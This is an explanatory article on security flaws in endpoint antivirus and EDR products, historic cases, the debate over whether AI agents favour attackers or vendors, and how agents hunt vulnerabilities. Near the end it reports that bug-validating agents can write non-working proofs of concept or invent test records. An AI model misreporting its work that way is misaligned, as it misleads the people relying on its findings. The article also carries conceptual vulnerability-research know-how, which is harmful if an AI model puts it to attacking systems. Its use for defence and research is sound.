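# Using AI to find vulnerabilities in endpoint security products

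## What endpoint security software does and how it can fail

An endpoint security product is software that runs on a computer to prevent, detect or respond to attacks. Endpoints are the machines that a network connects, such as laptops and servers. The oldest endpoint security products are antivirus programs, which scan files and block or remove malicious ones. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software came later. It records activity on a computer, flags suspicious behaviour and lets defenders act on it. Many vendors now sell antivirus and EDR together. The part of the product that runs on the computer is called the sensor. The rest, including the console where a security team reads alerts, often runs on the vendor's servers.

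Like any large program, an endpoint security product contains vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone do what the software should forbid. Researchers now use language models to look for them, and exploits (working attacks on a flaw) against Microsoft Defender, CrowdStrike Falcon, Kaspersky and Avast appeared in 2026. But these kinds of flaws are much older than the models, and most result from what the product has to do. It needs broad privileges on the machine because it must read every file, including malicious ones, and delete any it classifies as dangerous. An attacker who can trick it into misusing those privileges gains them too.

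### One file's path through a product

Suppose an email arrives on a Windows computer with a compressed archive attached, and the mail program saves the archive to disk. The security product is notified of the new file immediately through a kernel driver, which is code that runs in the operating system's core. The driver is registered with Windows as a file system filter, so Windows calls it whenever a program creates or changes a file. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives several reasons for using a kernel driver. It can monitor activity across the whole system, it can load early in the boot sequence, ahead of malware that starts before ordinary programs do, and it is sometimes faster. It is also hard to disable, even for an intruder with administrator rights. CrowdStrike's EDR product, Falcon, loads four drivers by Microsoft's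 count.

When an ordinary program fails, Windows can close and restart it, but a failure in kernel code, such as a driver, can stop the whole machine. The typical flaw in a driver is a memory error, where the code reads or writes outside the memory meant for it. In the kernel, a stray read often causes a crash, and a stray write can be much worse because an attacker who controls the data being written may be able to take over the computer.

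To check the archive for malware, the product has to read its contents. Its scanning engine has a parser for each format it supports, which is code that reads a file and works out its structure. Packed programs are harder to handle than archives. Malware authors often run their programs through a packer, a tool that compresses a program and so changes the bytes a scanner reads. Ormandy (2016), a researcher on Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities in widely used software, wrote that vendors build dedicated unpackers for the common packers and an emulator for the rest. The emulator imitates a computer closely enough for the packed program to unpack itself. Unpackers and emulators are both complicated, and Ormandy considered code of this sort extremely hard to make safe.

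An attacker may have chosen every byte the parser reads. In a buffer overflow, the classic error, the parser sets aside too little memory for a piece of data, copies the data in anyway, and overwrites whatever was next to it. Stevens (2018) argues in *Windows Defender's Sandbox* that Defender's engine probably contains many bugs because it has a lot of code for a lot of formats, and that it runs with high privileges. The engine also reads a file before anyone has decided whether to open it.

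After unpacking the archive, the engine compares the contents with known malware and applies heuristics and small machine-learning models that run on the computer itself. Microsoft's documentation for Defender lists these local checks and behaviour analysis before cloud checks. An EDR sensor also uses records of past events. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the Falcon sensor keeps a filtered record of events on the machine and combines it with live activity. This means a program that looks harmless on its own can still be flagged for what it does next.

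Rules of this kind become outdated, so vendors keep replacing them. Microsoft (2017) said in a security advisory that it usually updated its malware definitions three times a day and its engine about once a month. Falcon receives many of its pattern-matching rules from the cloud, in what CrowdStrike calls channel files. CrowdStrike stresses that these files contain configuration data and no code, but software in the kernel acts on them. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to a Microsoft figure cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Hospitals and airlines were among the organisations affected.

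The cause was a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February 2024, CrowdStrike had added a new type of rule for monitoring how programs on a machine communicate with one another. The rule type's definition listed 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because every rule in testing, and every early rule in the field, had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. One of the two rules in the July update required that value, so the sensor read past the end of its list, inside the kernel, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's tool for checking rules before release was also written for 21 inputs, so it passed the update, which the company then released without a staged rollout to a few machines first. CrowdStrike has since added the missing bounds check and staged deployment, and it lets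 customers choose when and where they take such updates.

This failure involved no attacker, but it is still a security flaw because an update channel reaches every customer's machine with the vendor's authority. A sensor that accepts an update without properly checking its contents or origin is dangerous whether the bad file comes from an engineer's mistake or from an intruder.

Local checks are enough for many files. When they are inconclusive, Defender first sends metadata about the file to a cloud service, which can respond within milliseconds (Microsoft, 2017). If the metadata is not enough, the service can request a copy of the file for closer inspection, which may include detonation (running the file somewhere safe to see what it does). According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender can briefly keep the file from opening while it waits for the verdict.

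Several programs may handle a single email attachment, including the driver, the scanning service, the component that talks to the cloud, and perhaps a window that shows the user a warning. Companies usually also have a management server that sends commands to the sensors. These components exchange messages, and the recipient of a request has to check that the sender is allowed to make it. If a privileged service skips this check, an ordinary program can use the service's privileges. *Using Malware Self-Defence Mechanism to Harden Defence and Remediation Tools* (2018) summarises earlier work by a researcher named Xue, who listed four sources of vulnerability in antivirus software, including its management components and the network protocols that connect them. Xue advised vendors to audit their own products and to fuzz them, which means feeding them large numbers of malformed inputs and watching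 for failures.

If the product decides that the archive contains malware, a service on the computer deletes the file, repairs it or moves it to quarantine. Malware can be anywhere on a disk, so the service needs permission to delete nearly any file. On Windows it commonly runs as SYSTEM, the account that the operating system uses for its most trusted work. The typical flaw at this stage is a race condition. The product identifies a file as malicious, then uses the file's path to find it again and delete it a little later. If someone changes where the path leads in the meantime, the product deletes something else. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The code does what its developers wrote, but they wrongly assumed that the path would still lead to the same file, so this is a logic error rather than a memory safety error.

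### What such a flaw is worth to an attacker

An intruder often starts by running a program with one employee's rights, perhaps through a phishing email or a stolen password. On a well-run network, those rights don't allow much. To get SYSTEM rights, the intruder needs privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on a machine than one was given. An endpoint security product is a good target for this because it already runs with SYSTEM rights. A company is also likely to have the same product on most of its machines, so an intruder can use a single flaw on all of them.

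Wanner (2014), in *Symantec Endpoint Protection Privilege Escalation Zero Day*, reported an early example. While testing a customer's defences, the security firm Offensive Security had found several vulnerabilities in Symantec's product that appeared to let an ordinary user become SYSTEM. They were zero-days, vulnerabilities that have no fix when someone finds, publishes or uses them. Symantec was still investigating when the news came out.

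Most of the flaws along the file's path need a foothold of this sort. The clean-up service acts on files already on the disk, and the internal message channels mostly carry requests from programs already running there, so an attacker must first get something onto the machine. The same is largely true of a driver's request interface. The parser is the main exception because it reads files that strangers send. A memory error in a parser can let a remote attacker run code as SYSTEM by sending an email, even if the recipient never opens it. The Register's *Project Zero bod says antivirus black market is growing* (2015) reported that Ormandy had found signs of an active trade in antivirus exploits.

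Not every bug can be exploited. Researchers usually support a vulnerability report with a proof of concept, a program or input that demonstrates the bug, but often it only causes a crash. Turning a crash into control of a machine takes further work and is sometimes impossible. CrowdStrike maintained in its *Tech Analysis* (2024) that nobody could use the bug behind its 2024 failure to gain privileges or run code remotely. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim fits the facts of the bug, which read memory out of bounds but wrote nothing.

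### Project Zero and the antivirus engines

Most commercial security products are closed-source, meaning the vendor ships machine code and keeps the source code private. Outsiders looking for flaws must study the machine code, watch how the program behaves, or both. Fuzzing suits this work well because it can be done without the source code. In 2015, Ormandy and his colleagues at Project Zero were trying to make fuzzing more efficient, and he applied some of the new techniques to antivirus software, starting with ESET's product in June, followed by Kaspersky's in September.

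Ormandy's findings on Kaspersky filled dozens of reports, according to his account in SecurityWeek's *Security Software Increases Exposure to Attacks*. They covered file scanning, network intrusion detection, the inspection of encrypted web traffic and the product's browser integration. He said many of the critical vulnerabilities would have been easy to exploit, and at least one required only that an email arrive. Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that its first fix reached customers within 24 hours of the company learning of the problem, through the automatic channel that delivers malware definitions. It also turned on a standard protection against buffer overflows for the code that unpacks containers, which suggests that this code had been running without it. Some of Ormandy's reports were still open when he published. He wanted vendors to go further and run their parsers, unpackers and emulators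 in a sandbox, a process with so few rights that an attacker gains little by taking it over.

Ormandy's findings on Symantec, in June 2016, were worse. Symantec ran its unpackers inside the Windows kernel, where a buffer overflow in one of them corrupted the operating system's memory. On Linux and Mac, the same flaw gave an attacker root, the equivalent of SYSTEM. Because the driver intercepted every file on its way to disk, a victim only had to receive a malicious file, and a worm could have spread this way without human help. Symantec used one core engine across its range, so the flaws were in nearly every product it sold under the Symantec and Norton brands. *Symantec and Norton Security Products Contain Critical Vulnerabilities* (2016), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, listed 24 affected products, while Fortune (2016) reported 25.

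The same alert lists eight CVEs, which are public identifiers for vulnerabilities. One CVE can cover several issues, and eight understates how many flaws Symantec's engine had. Ormandy also noticed that the engine contained code from open-source libraries that Symantec had not updated for at least seven years. Dozens of vulnerabilities in those libraries were already public, some with published exploits, and they affected Symantec too. Anyone who recognised the libraries could have looked up these flaws without great skill at reverse engineering.

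Symantec fixed the bugs quickly, and Ormandy thanked its security team. But some of the products could not update themselves, so administrators had to apply the patches. US-CERT urged them to do so immediately.

The following year Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found a similar hole in Defender, which comes with Windows. If the engine scanned a specially made file, the file's author could run code as SYSTEM. Real-time protection made an attack easier because it scanned files automatically. Microsoft released an emergency fix on 8 May 2017, as CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* records, and expected automatic updates to reach machines within 48 hours. The constant updating that crashed Falcon customers' machines in 2024 also lets vendors repair flaws like this one in days.

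Kaspersky and Microsoft said at the time that nobody had seen the flaws in their products used in attacks, and US-CERT said the same of the flaws in Symantec's. These statements are only mildly reassuring, because an attack of this kind takes over the software that a customer relies on to notice attacks.

Microsoft eventually made a sandbox available for Defender in late 2018. In its announcement, Microsoft explained that the antivirus was a natural target because it runs with high privileges, and that researchers inside and outside the company had already found ways to attack it. Moving security software out of the kernel is a larger and slower change.

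### Or Yair's file-deleting tools

In 2022, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach reported flaws that better parsers would not have prevented. He was studying wipers, malware that destroys data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Next-Gen* counted at least twelve new wiper families that year, many linked to the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The wipers Yair looked at generally needed administrator rights, and an EDR product could detect them opening and overwriting files. He wondered whether a program with no special rights could get the security product to delete files for it.

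SafeBreach (2022) reports that Yair exploited the race in the clean-up stage to make security products delete files other than the thre ​ats they had detected. His first attempts failed because some products held on to the suspicious file, so he could change nothing before they acted, and others detected that the threat had gone and took no further action. He then found a way to lengthen the gap between detection and deletion, and succeeded against six of the 11 products he tested: Microsoft Defender, Defender for Endpoint, Trend Micro Apex One, Avast, AVG and SentinelOne's EDR. On the two Microsoft products, he could delete whole directories but not select individual files. His proof of concept, which he called Aikido, could leave a computer unable to start. It needed only an ordinary user's rights, but an attacker would still have had to gain that level of access first.

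SecurityWeek's *Vulnerabilities Allow Researcher to Turn Security Products Into Wipers* noted that a Windows feature for guarding chosen folders against ransomware also failed to stop the deletions, because it exempts security products. Each layer was designed, for sensible reasons, to trust the one above it. Fuzzing that looks for crashes would probably never have found the problem, since nothing crashed. Yair found it by thinking about what the products were allowed to do and who could influence those actions.

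It is harder to say how common the flaw was. Yair told Infosecurity Magazine that about half the EDR market was vulnerable, but his sample was the products SafeBreach had access to. The published counts also differ. The magazine reports that he succeeded against six of seven products and had not tested those from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cylance, McAfee and Bitdefender. *Zero-Day Flaws Found in Several Leading EDR, AV Solutions* (Goldman, 2022) lists the same five vendors as tested and not vulnerable, which fits SafeBreach's own total of 11. On that count, the mistake was avoidable, since five vendors had avoided it, though four others had made it in some form.

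SafeBreach reported the flaws in July and August 2022 and waited until December to publish them, while the vendors worked on fixes. Microsoft fixed the engine that both of its products share. Trend Micro issued patches, and Gen, which owns Avast and AVG, sent its users an automatic update in October. SentinelOne gave Yair a fixed version to test, but he could not get a CVE number from the company. The three public CVEs cover five of the six products, so judging the vendors by their CVE counts would miss the flaw in SentinelOne's product.

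## Three views of what AI changes

Ormandy found flaws by fuzzing, and Yair found his by thinking about whose files a security product would delete. Few people do either well. Language models make this sort of skill easier to come by, especially when they run as agents, working in a loop with tools such as a debugger and a test machine. People in the security industry, many of whom have something to sell, disagree about who gains from that. Some say attackers, some say vendors, and others think the talk of AI mostly distracts from products that were already weak.

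### Attackers gain more

Justin Elze of TrustedSec, which sells security testing, argues in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (2026) that endpoint security products have long depended on being hard to understand. Vendors kept their detection rules, scoring thresholds and file formats private, and most attackers lacked the time or the specialist knowledge to work them out. Elze thinks language models have removed much of that protection. TrustedSec tried them on five commercial products, and he says analysis that used to take skilled people weeks took days.

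A product can't hide its workings completely, because its sensor has to make some decisions on the customer's machine. Whatever the sensor needs for those decisions must be there in some form, and anyone with a copy of the product can study it. Some vendors refuse to sell to researchers. Elze doubts that this stops attackers, since copies get out through customer trials and other routes. He thinks the refusal mostly slows down independent researchers and small labs.

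Most of Elze's essay is about detection. An attacker who knows what a product looks for also knows what it misses. But the same analysis also turns up vulnerabilities, because it covers the parsers, the update mechanism, the message channels between components and the services that run as SYSTEM. Elze reports that methods developed on one product worked on others with little change, which he attributes to vendors facing the same pressures and arriving at similar designs. Attackers can also compare a new version with the old one to see what the vendor changed, including flaws it fixed without saying so.

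Elze accepts that vendors can use the same models and have better material to work with, including the source code, data from customers' machines and test systems. He calls the asymmetry "procedural" rather than technical. An attacker can use a finding as soon as it works, while a vendor has to assess it, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else, try it on a few customers and then release it in stages. Elze estimates that the process takes attackers days and vendors weeks or quarters. Vendors can't just drop these steps. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 had skipped the staged rollout.

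In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, Otto (2026) interviewed security leaders who expect attackers to have the advantage for a while. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant and now Armadin, a company that builds AI attack agents, predicted "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". He said a single attacker can make work for millions of defenders, and speed makes that imbalance worse. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, said that once Chinese models that anyone can download caught up with the American models of March 2026, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" would be able to do what elite researchers do. He added that the models available when he spoke were much better at finding flaws than at turning them into exploits that defeat the protections in modern processors. He thought that might change within six months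 or a year.

Some endpoint vendors talk this way too. CrowdStrike's *Frontier AI is redefining the threat landscape*, a page advertising one of its services, says that frontier AI is "accelerating attacker advantage". CrowdStrike benefits commercially from this concern. ITPro's *'The threat landscape is moving so quickly'* reported warnings about AI from CrowdStrike's chief executive alongside the company's hopes for "the largest market opportunity in our history".

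### Vendors gain more

Palo Alto Networks sells firewalls and an endpoint product, Cortex XDR. In April 2026 it began testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave access to selected organisations. Anthropic at first limited the model to these organisations because of the harm it could do if misused. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that Palo Alto was also among the few companies with access to OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

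Palo Alto Networks argues that such a head start is worth a lot if vendors use it. The May edition of its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) advises readers to "find and fix before attackers find and exploit". By then the company had scanned more than 130 of its own products with the new models and issued fixes for what they found. It estimated that organisations had three to five months before AI-made exploits started to become normal, which put the end of that window between August and October 2026. In the longer run, it wants models to check code while programmers are still writing it, so that fewer flaws reach customers.

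Palo Alto Networks doesn't think the head start will last. In the April edition of its guide, it warned that attackers would get similar models, and that each patch shows them a flaw in every machine that hasn't installed it. Elze would agree with that much. The company recommends its own products in both editions.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) puts more emphasis on the advantages of owning the code. It describes MDASH, a system in which more than 100 specialised agents search the company's code, debate one another's findings and try to prove them. Much of this code is private, so commercial language models were not trained on it, and it follows internal conventions that are hard for a model to infer. Microsoft's engineers can write plug-ins that supply these conventions. For one Windows component that handles log files, they built a plug-in that generates test files so that the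 system can check whether a suspected flaw is real. MDASH also uses the code's change history. An outsider with only the machine code would first have to reconstruct this information.

Microsoft also has an answer to the complaint about procedure. Every finding has an owner inside the company and a target date of Patch Tuesday, when Microsoft releases its monthly fixes. Microsoft says findings go through the same process as any other code change, which keeps them from stalling in a backlog. In *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape*, it also promises to release detections for Defender at the same time as the fixes, to give some protection to customers who have not patched yet. The company hopes that measures like these will "tilt the balance in favor of defenders". It has a commercial interest in them, since it sells Defender and was preparing to offer its scanning system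 to customers.

In a March essay for PentesterLab (2026), the security training company he runs, Louis Nyffenegger argues that AI agents help everyone who looks for zero-days, but that teams selling exploits can't use the best models. Finding a zero-day used to take expertise, luck and resilience, he writes, and agents make luck and resilience matter much less because they never get bored. But exploit sellers work in great secrecy, many of them on networks with no internet connection, and can't send a target's code to Anthropic or OpenAI. They have to use models they can run themselves, which Nyffenegger says are weaker and always months behind. A company that checks its own code can use the best model available.

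He also points out that modern exploits are usually chains. The attacker uses one flaw to get in, another to escape a sandbox, and a third to gain higher privileges, so the defender can stop the attack by breaking any one link. The defender can also fix a weakness without first showing that it is exploitable. If the code looks fragile, someone can rewrite it and add a test so that the flaw doesn't come back. Doing this regularly makes it hard for attackers to keep any chain working from one version to the next.

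Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reached a milder version of this conclusion later in 2026. Its editors, who don't sell security products, thought defenders had "at least a temporary advantage" but that installing fixes quickly was still a problem.

### Could the flaws run out?

If vendors keep finding and fixing flaws, there may eventually be fewer left to find. Tony Anscombe of ESET, which sells endpoint products, considers this possibility in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, written after the security conference in August 2026. He writes that people could never have checked all the software written over the past 30 years, but AI might. After that, only better models would find new flaws in old code. Developers would meanwhile run the same checks on new code before releasing it. Endpoint products would benefit a lot, since they can contain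 very old code, as Symantec's did.

Anscombe allows that this may be "misplaced optimism". His account of a keynote at the conference gives one reason for doubt. Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University and his students had used older GPT models to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They found around 300, compared with a reported 479 for Mythos. They attributed the difference to the workflow around Mythos, and when they built similar workflows for three GPT models, the count rose to about 600. Training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities raised it to roughly 1,000, more than the team could write up and report. If a change of method can triple the count in one program, it is hard to know how many flaws are left to find.

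Anthropic's security chief is more confident. In October 2026 he predicted that the industry would reach "vulnzero", a state with no vulnerabilities, once AI tools became cheap enough for developers to check all code before release, according to Business Today's *Things will “get a lot worse”*. Before then, the industry would have to get through about 18 months of attackers using AI against older software. Anthropic sells models that could do the checking. Critics replied that AI companies were making the threat worse before the defences were ready. In the meantime, he told security leaders to ask their boards for help with "the basics" rather than with AI.

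### The products were weak already

The sceptics would say that the problem has always been basic flaws in security products. In early September 2026, a pseudonymous researcher called Nightmare Eclipse published an exploit for a zero-day in CrowdStrike Falcon, soon after doing the same for Kaspersky's and Avast's products. Expert Insights' *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Three Zero-Days In A Week, Two In Security Software* (2026) reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont checked all three exploits and found that they worked. In a post quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Beaumont called it an open secret among researchers that "most cybersecurity products are crap at cybersecurity". He mentioned VPN products (which connect remote workers to a company's network) that let ransomware groups in, elementary mistakes in handling file paths, and EDR products that disable computers and are trivial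 to bypass.

Beaumont hoped the exploits would make vendors raise their standards. He wanted them to stop hyping hypothetical AI attacks and secure their own products, according to *Nightmare Eclipse обнародовал эксплоит для уязвимости в CrowdStrike Falcon* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер. Posting as gossithedog, he told security chiefs that talk of defending at "machine speed" was "AI sales speak" for "buy our magic box". He accepts that some attackers use AI to write phishing emails and scripts, but says these are based on existing attacks, so the controls companies already have should cover them.

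The new exploits give this view some support. The Falcon exploit abuses a feature that removes suspicious macros (small programs inside Office documents). Expert Insights noticed that two of the same researcher's exploits for Defender also targeted the clean-up stage. Yair had shown in 2022 that this stage was dangerous, so vendors had years to examine it. Gen Digital, which owns Avast, told Expert Insights that it reviews its clean-up code as carefully as its detection code. The Avast flaw was in a different part of the product, the sandbox for analysing suspicious files.

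People have made complaints like Beaumont's for years. Ringzer0's *Security Products Don't Have To Suck* (2025), a conference keynote listing, repeats a joke that was already about 15 years old that, judging by quality, companies would be better off defending their networks with Microsoft Word than with a Check Point firewall.

Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the blog flyingpenguin, makes a similar case against Palo Alto's May announcement. He argues that the flaws were of familiar kinds, which static analysers (tools that check code without running it) have been finding in such products for more than twenty years. Attackers were already using the most serious Palo Alto flaw that month, and the company did not credit AI with finding it. Ottenheimer also worries that customers who believe in an urgent AI threat may buy AI products and neglect dull work such as patching promptly and restricting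 access to management interfaces.

Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3, told Kantrowitz in *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps* that "the attacker didn't need Mythos to hack you." Horizon3 sponsored the interview. His point could be true even if AI is very good at finding flaws. If attackers already had enough flaws to work with, the most useful remedy may be ordinary care by vendors. After the Falcon exploit, Oliver Spence, chief executive of the security firm CybaVerse, called for something similar, saying that vendors should test their products continually and fix them quickly.

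### Where the views part

These arguments are partly compatible, and the remaining disagreements are largely about facts. The first is whether agents can work without source code. Elze's case depends on their being able to, because an attacker usually has only the closed-source binary. Nyffenegger's method has a model go through a project's source files one at a time, which outsiders can't do with a closed-source product. The vendor has the source code, but this advantage shrinks as models get better at reading machine code.

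AI's success on other software may also not carry over to endpoint products. The Arizona State team worked on Linux, whose source code is public, and the new flaws in Microsoft's announcement were mainly in Windows networking. Endpoint products contain broadly similar drivers and parsers, but an agent that relies on crashes to confirm flaws could miss a logic error like the one Yair found. Nyffenegger's point about chains may not transfer well either. The flaw that Ormandy and Silvanovich found in Defender could take an attacker from one file to SYSTEM, so there was no chain of flaws to break.

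Microsoft's plug-ins suggest that source access helps a vendor a good deal. A sceptic could answer that vendors have always had their own source code, and that Symantec still shipped libraries with publicly known flaws for years. The cleanest test would be to give the same model the same product with and without its source and compare what it finds. Even a large difference would matter only for vendors that look for flaws and fix them.

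The last dispute is over whether fixes reach customers in time. Elze's estimate of weeks or quarters may be too long for endpoint products, since many can update themselves within days, as Defender did in 2017. But automatic updates help only once there is a fix to send, and five days after the Falcon exploit appeared, CrowdStrike was still telling customers to turn the affected feature off. Microsoft's plan to release detections alongside its fixes may also help less with endpoint products, because the flaw could be in the program meant to do the detecting.

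## How an AI agent searches a program for flaws

Researchers had automated much of the search for vulnerabilities before language models could read code, and agents still rely on the older tools.

### The older methods

Static analysis examines code without running it. One common form, taint analysis, follows attacker-controlled data from where it enters the program and warns if it can reach a risky operation. The analysis has to allow for everything the program might do, including things that never happen in practice, so it raises many false alarms. People also have to write the rules it uses.

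Fuzzing, which Ormandy used on antivirus engines, is only partly random. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, then vary the inputs that reach new code. A crash is good evidence of a bug. But random changes seldom produce an input that follows a complicated format, and a fuzzer spends little time on a section of code once its inputs stop reaching new parts of it. Someone also has to write a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test.

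Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, like x in an equation. It follows a path through the program, collects the conditions an input must meet to take that path, and uses a solver to find an input that meets them all. This can get past checks that stop a fuzzer, but the number of paths grows so fast that the method is impractical for most large programs.

These methods work best on errors that look the same in every program, such as a write outside a buffer. They help much less with logic errors like the one Yair found. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a missing permission check. A tester has to understand the application to know that the check should be there.

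Language models can supply some of that understanding, and agents can act on it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent looks at the current state of the task, picks an action such as running a scanner, and uses the result to decide what to do next.

### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

In 2024 an agent called Big Sleep, built by Project Zero and Google DeepMind, found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the error the same day, before it reached an official release.

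The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related bugs that the changes might not have fixed. The agent's first test failed because it needed an extension that the test setup lacked. The agent then searched the source code for another way to reach the same function, wrote a new database query and eventually crashed the program. The bug was only loosely related to the change the agent had started from, and the agent's explanations were vague until it had produced the crash.

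The team then tried to find the same bug by fuzzing, but hadn't found it after 150 CPU-hours. They admitted that their fuzzer was a poor fit for database queries, and thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. Big Sleep's public list has since grown to more than 70 vulnerabilities, according to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*.

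A larger test was the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams entered systems that had about 143 hours to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, while Zhang, Park and colleagues, who reviewed the competition's code and records, counted 25 in *SoK* (2026).

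For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs under good conditions. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Six of the seven teams' systems found flaws that the fuzzers had missed, 22 in all, and Zhang and colleagues largely credit the language models for this. In 15 of those cases, the system had been told which code had recently changed. Models also helped when an input had to follow a complex file format or survive compression. They did worse on long sequences of cryptographic steps, where small errors accumulated.

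The final scores are a poor guide to the models' abilities. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to its system having kept running while others failed. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which may have caused two of the leading systems to fail.

### Five phases of a search

Bajaj and colleagues at Arizona State University used agents on operating system kernels, firmware (the software built into devices) and web applications, and found that much the same five-phase workflow suited all three.

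The agent starts by working out where outside data enters the program, what the main components are and how they interact. The model builds this description from facts that conventional tools supply, such as which functions call which. The agent also looks for code taken from other projects. In the firmware work, it identified open-source projects that a device probably contained, then checked whether known flaws in them were still present, as they were in Symantec's engine.

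The next step is scoping, which means choosing which components to examine and which kinds of flaw to look for. In an antivirus engine, the parsers would be an obvious choice. Narrow tasks suit models because their context window, the amount of text they can consider at once, is limited. For firmware, the researchers gave Bluetooth and GPS to separate specialised agents. When they simply asked an agent to point out vulnerabilities in the firmware, it mostly produced guesses that were hard to confirm.

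In the third phase, the agent forms a hypothesis about a particular flaw. It might suspect that a length field in a file can exceed the buffer meant to hold the data. It can form the hypothesis by reading the code alone or by starting from the output of a fuzzer or a taint analyser. It can also direct those tools. In the Linux kernel, an agent picked out a group of functions that might interfere with one another and pointed a fuzzer at them, which exposed a race condition that more than four years of continuous fuzzing had missed. Two threads had to collide within a tiny window to trigger it, and until they did, nothing indicated that the fuzzer was getting close.

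Verification is the fourth phase. The model writes an input or a small test program, and ordinary software runs it and records what happens. If the test fails, the agent can revise the hypothesis or drop it.

In the fifth phase, people act on a confirmed flaw, usually by reporting or repairing it, though an attacker might combine it with others. Models can write patches quickly, but Zhang and colleagues found that many are wrong. They gave two patching agents the planted flaws from DARPA's competition, along with inputs that triggered them. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, experts rejected 38% from one agent and 46% from the other. Some patches only hid the symptom, for example by capping the number of repetitions in an endless loop without fixing the cause. Even the more accurate competition systems got roughly a fifth of their patches wrong.

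### Working from a binary

Big Sleep and the systems in DARPA's competition had the source code of the programs they searched. Outsiders studying an endpoint security product usually don't, so they start with a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code into approximate, readable source code.

Decompiled code lacks much of what the programmers wrote. *SK2Decompile* (2025) gives an example from database software where function names such as "deadlock_search" become labels such as "sub_FFB80", made from the function's address in memory. A reader or a model can then no longer use the name to learn what the function is for. Type information is also lost. Where the source code refers to a named field in a record, the decompiled version may show only an address with a number added to it. The reader then has to work out how big the record is before judging whether a write fits inside it. Lee, Kim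 and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, add that it can be hard to tell which function a piece of code will call.

Software makers sometimes publish symbols, the names of functions and data in a binary, as Microsoft does for its own Windows drivers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* that an agent reported fewer bugs without symbols. Older tools also have trouble with binaries. According to *VulDec* (2026), static vulnerability detectors tend to get worse or fail outright on decompiled code.

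Bajaj and colleagues found in their Windows work that models were ineffective on machine code that no tool had first made readable. They got a contrary result by accident when they told an agent to examine a closed-source Apple driver through a decompiler that wasn't running. The agent instead used a basic tool that lists the driver's machine instructions, and still found problems.

Testing is also harder without the source code. A tester who has it can rebuild the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program at the first bad memory access. Without those checks, the program may corrupt its own memory and keep running, then crash much later in a different part of its code. Because a crash in a kernel driver can stop the whole machine, researchers test drivers on virtual machines, simulated computers that they can replace with a clean copy so that damage from one test doesn't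 affect the next.

### Why verification decides the value of the output

Agents can produce suspected flaws much faster than people can check them. Irregular notes that in May 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model, without any tools, to find a serious flaw in Linux, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50. That ratio may be tolerable for a researcher looking for one good bug, but a vendor's security team would have to read every report.

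The most direct way to check a reported flaw is to run the proof of concept again on a clean machine and see whether the program crashes. The result doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the code. Asking a second model to review the flaw takes fewer resources and works for flaws that don't cause a crash, but the second model may misread the code in the same way as the first. *AnyPoC* (2026) warns that agents asked to validate bug reports are biased towards success. They may write a plausible proof of concept that doesn't work, or invent the record of a test. For this reason, Lee and colleagues count a flaw as confirmed only when a debugger has recorded the crash.

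In DARPA's competition, the organisers gave the teams 13 warnings from static analysis, five of them false, and asked which were real. Two teams relied mainly on a model's judgement and got 10 and 9 right. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, the runner-up, endorsed a warning only when it matched a crash their systems had produced. Trail of Bits gave one answer, which was correct. Team Atlanta gave eight, two of them wrong because it had matched real crashes to false warnings. Neither team could identify false warnings this way, because the lack of a crash is only weak evidence that a warning is false.

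Many systems, including Microsoft's MDASH, combine the two approaches. Kim and colleagues confirm that a crash is real through repeated runs on fresh virtual machines, and use a model to judge its cause and whether someone has already reported it.

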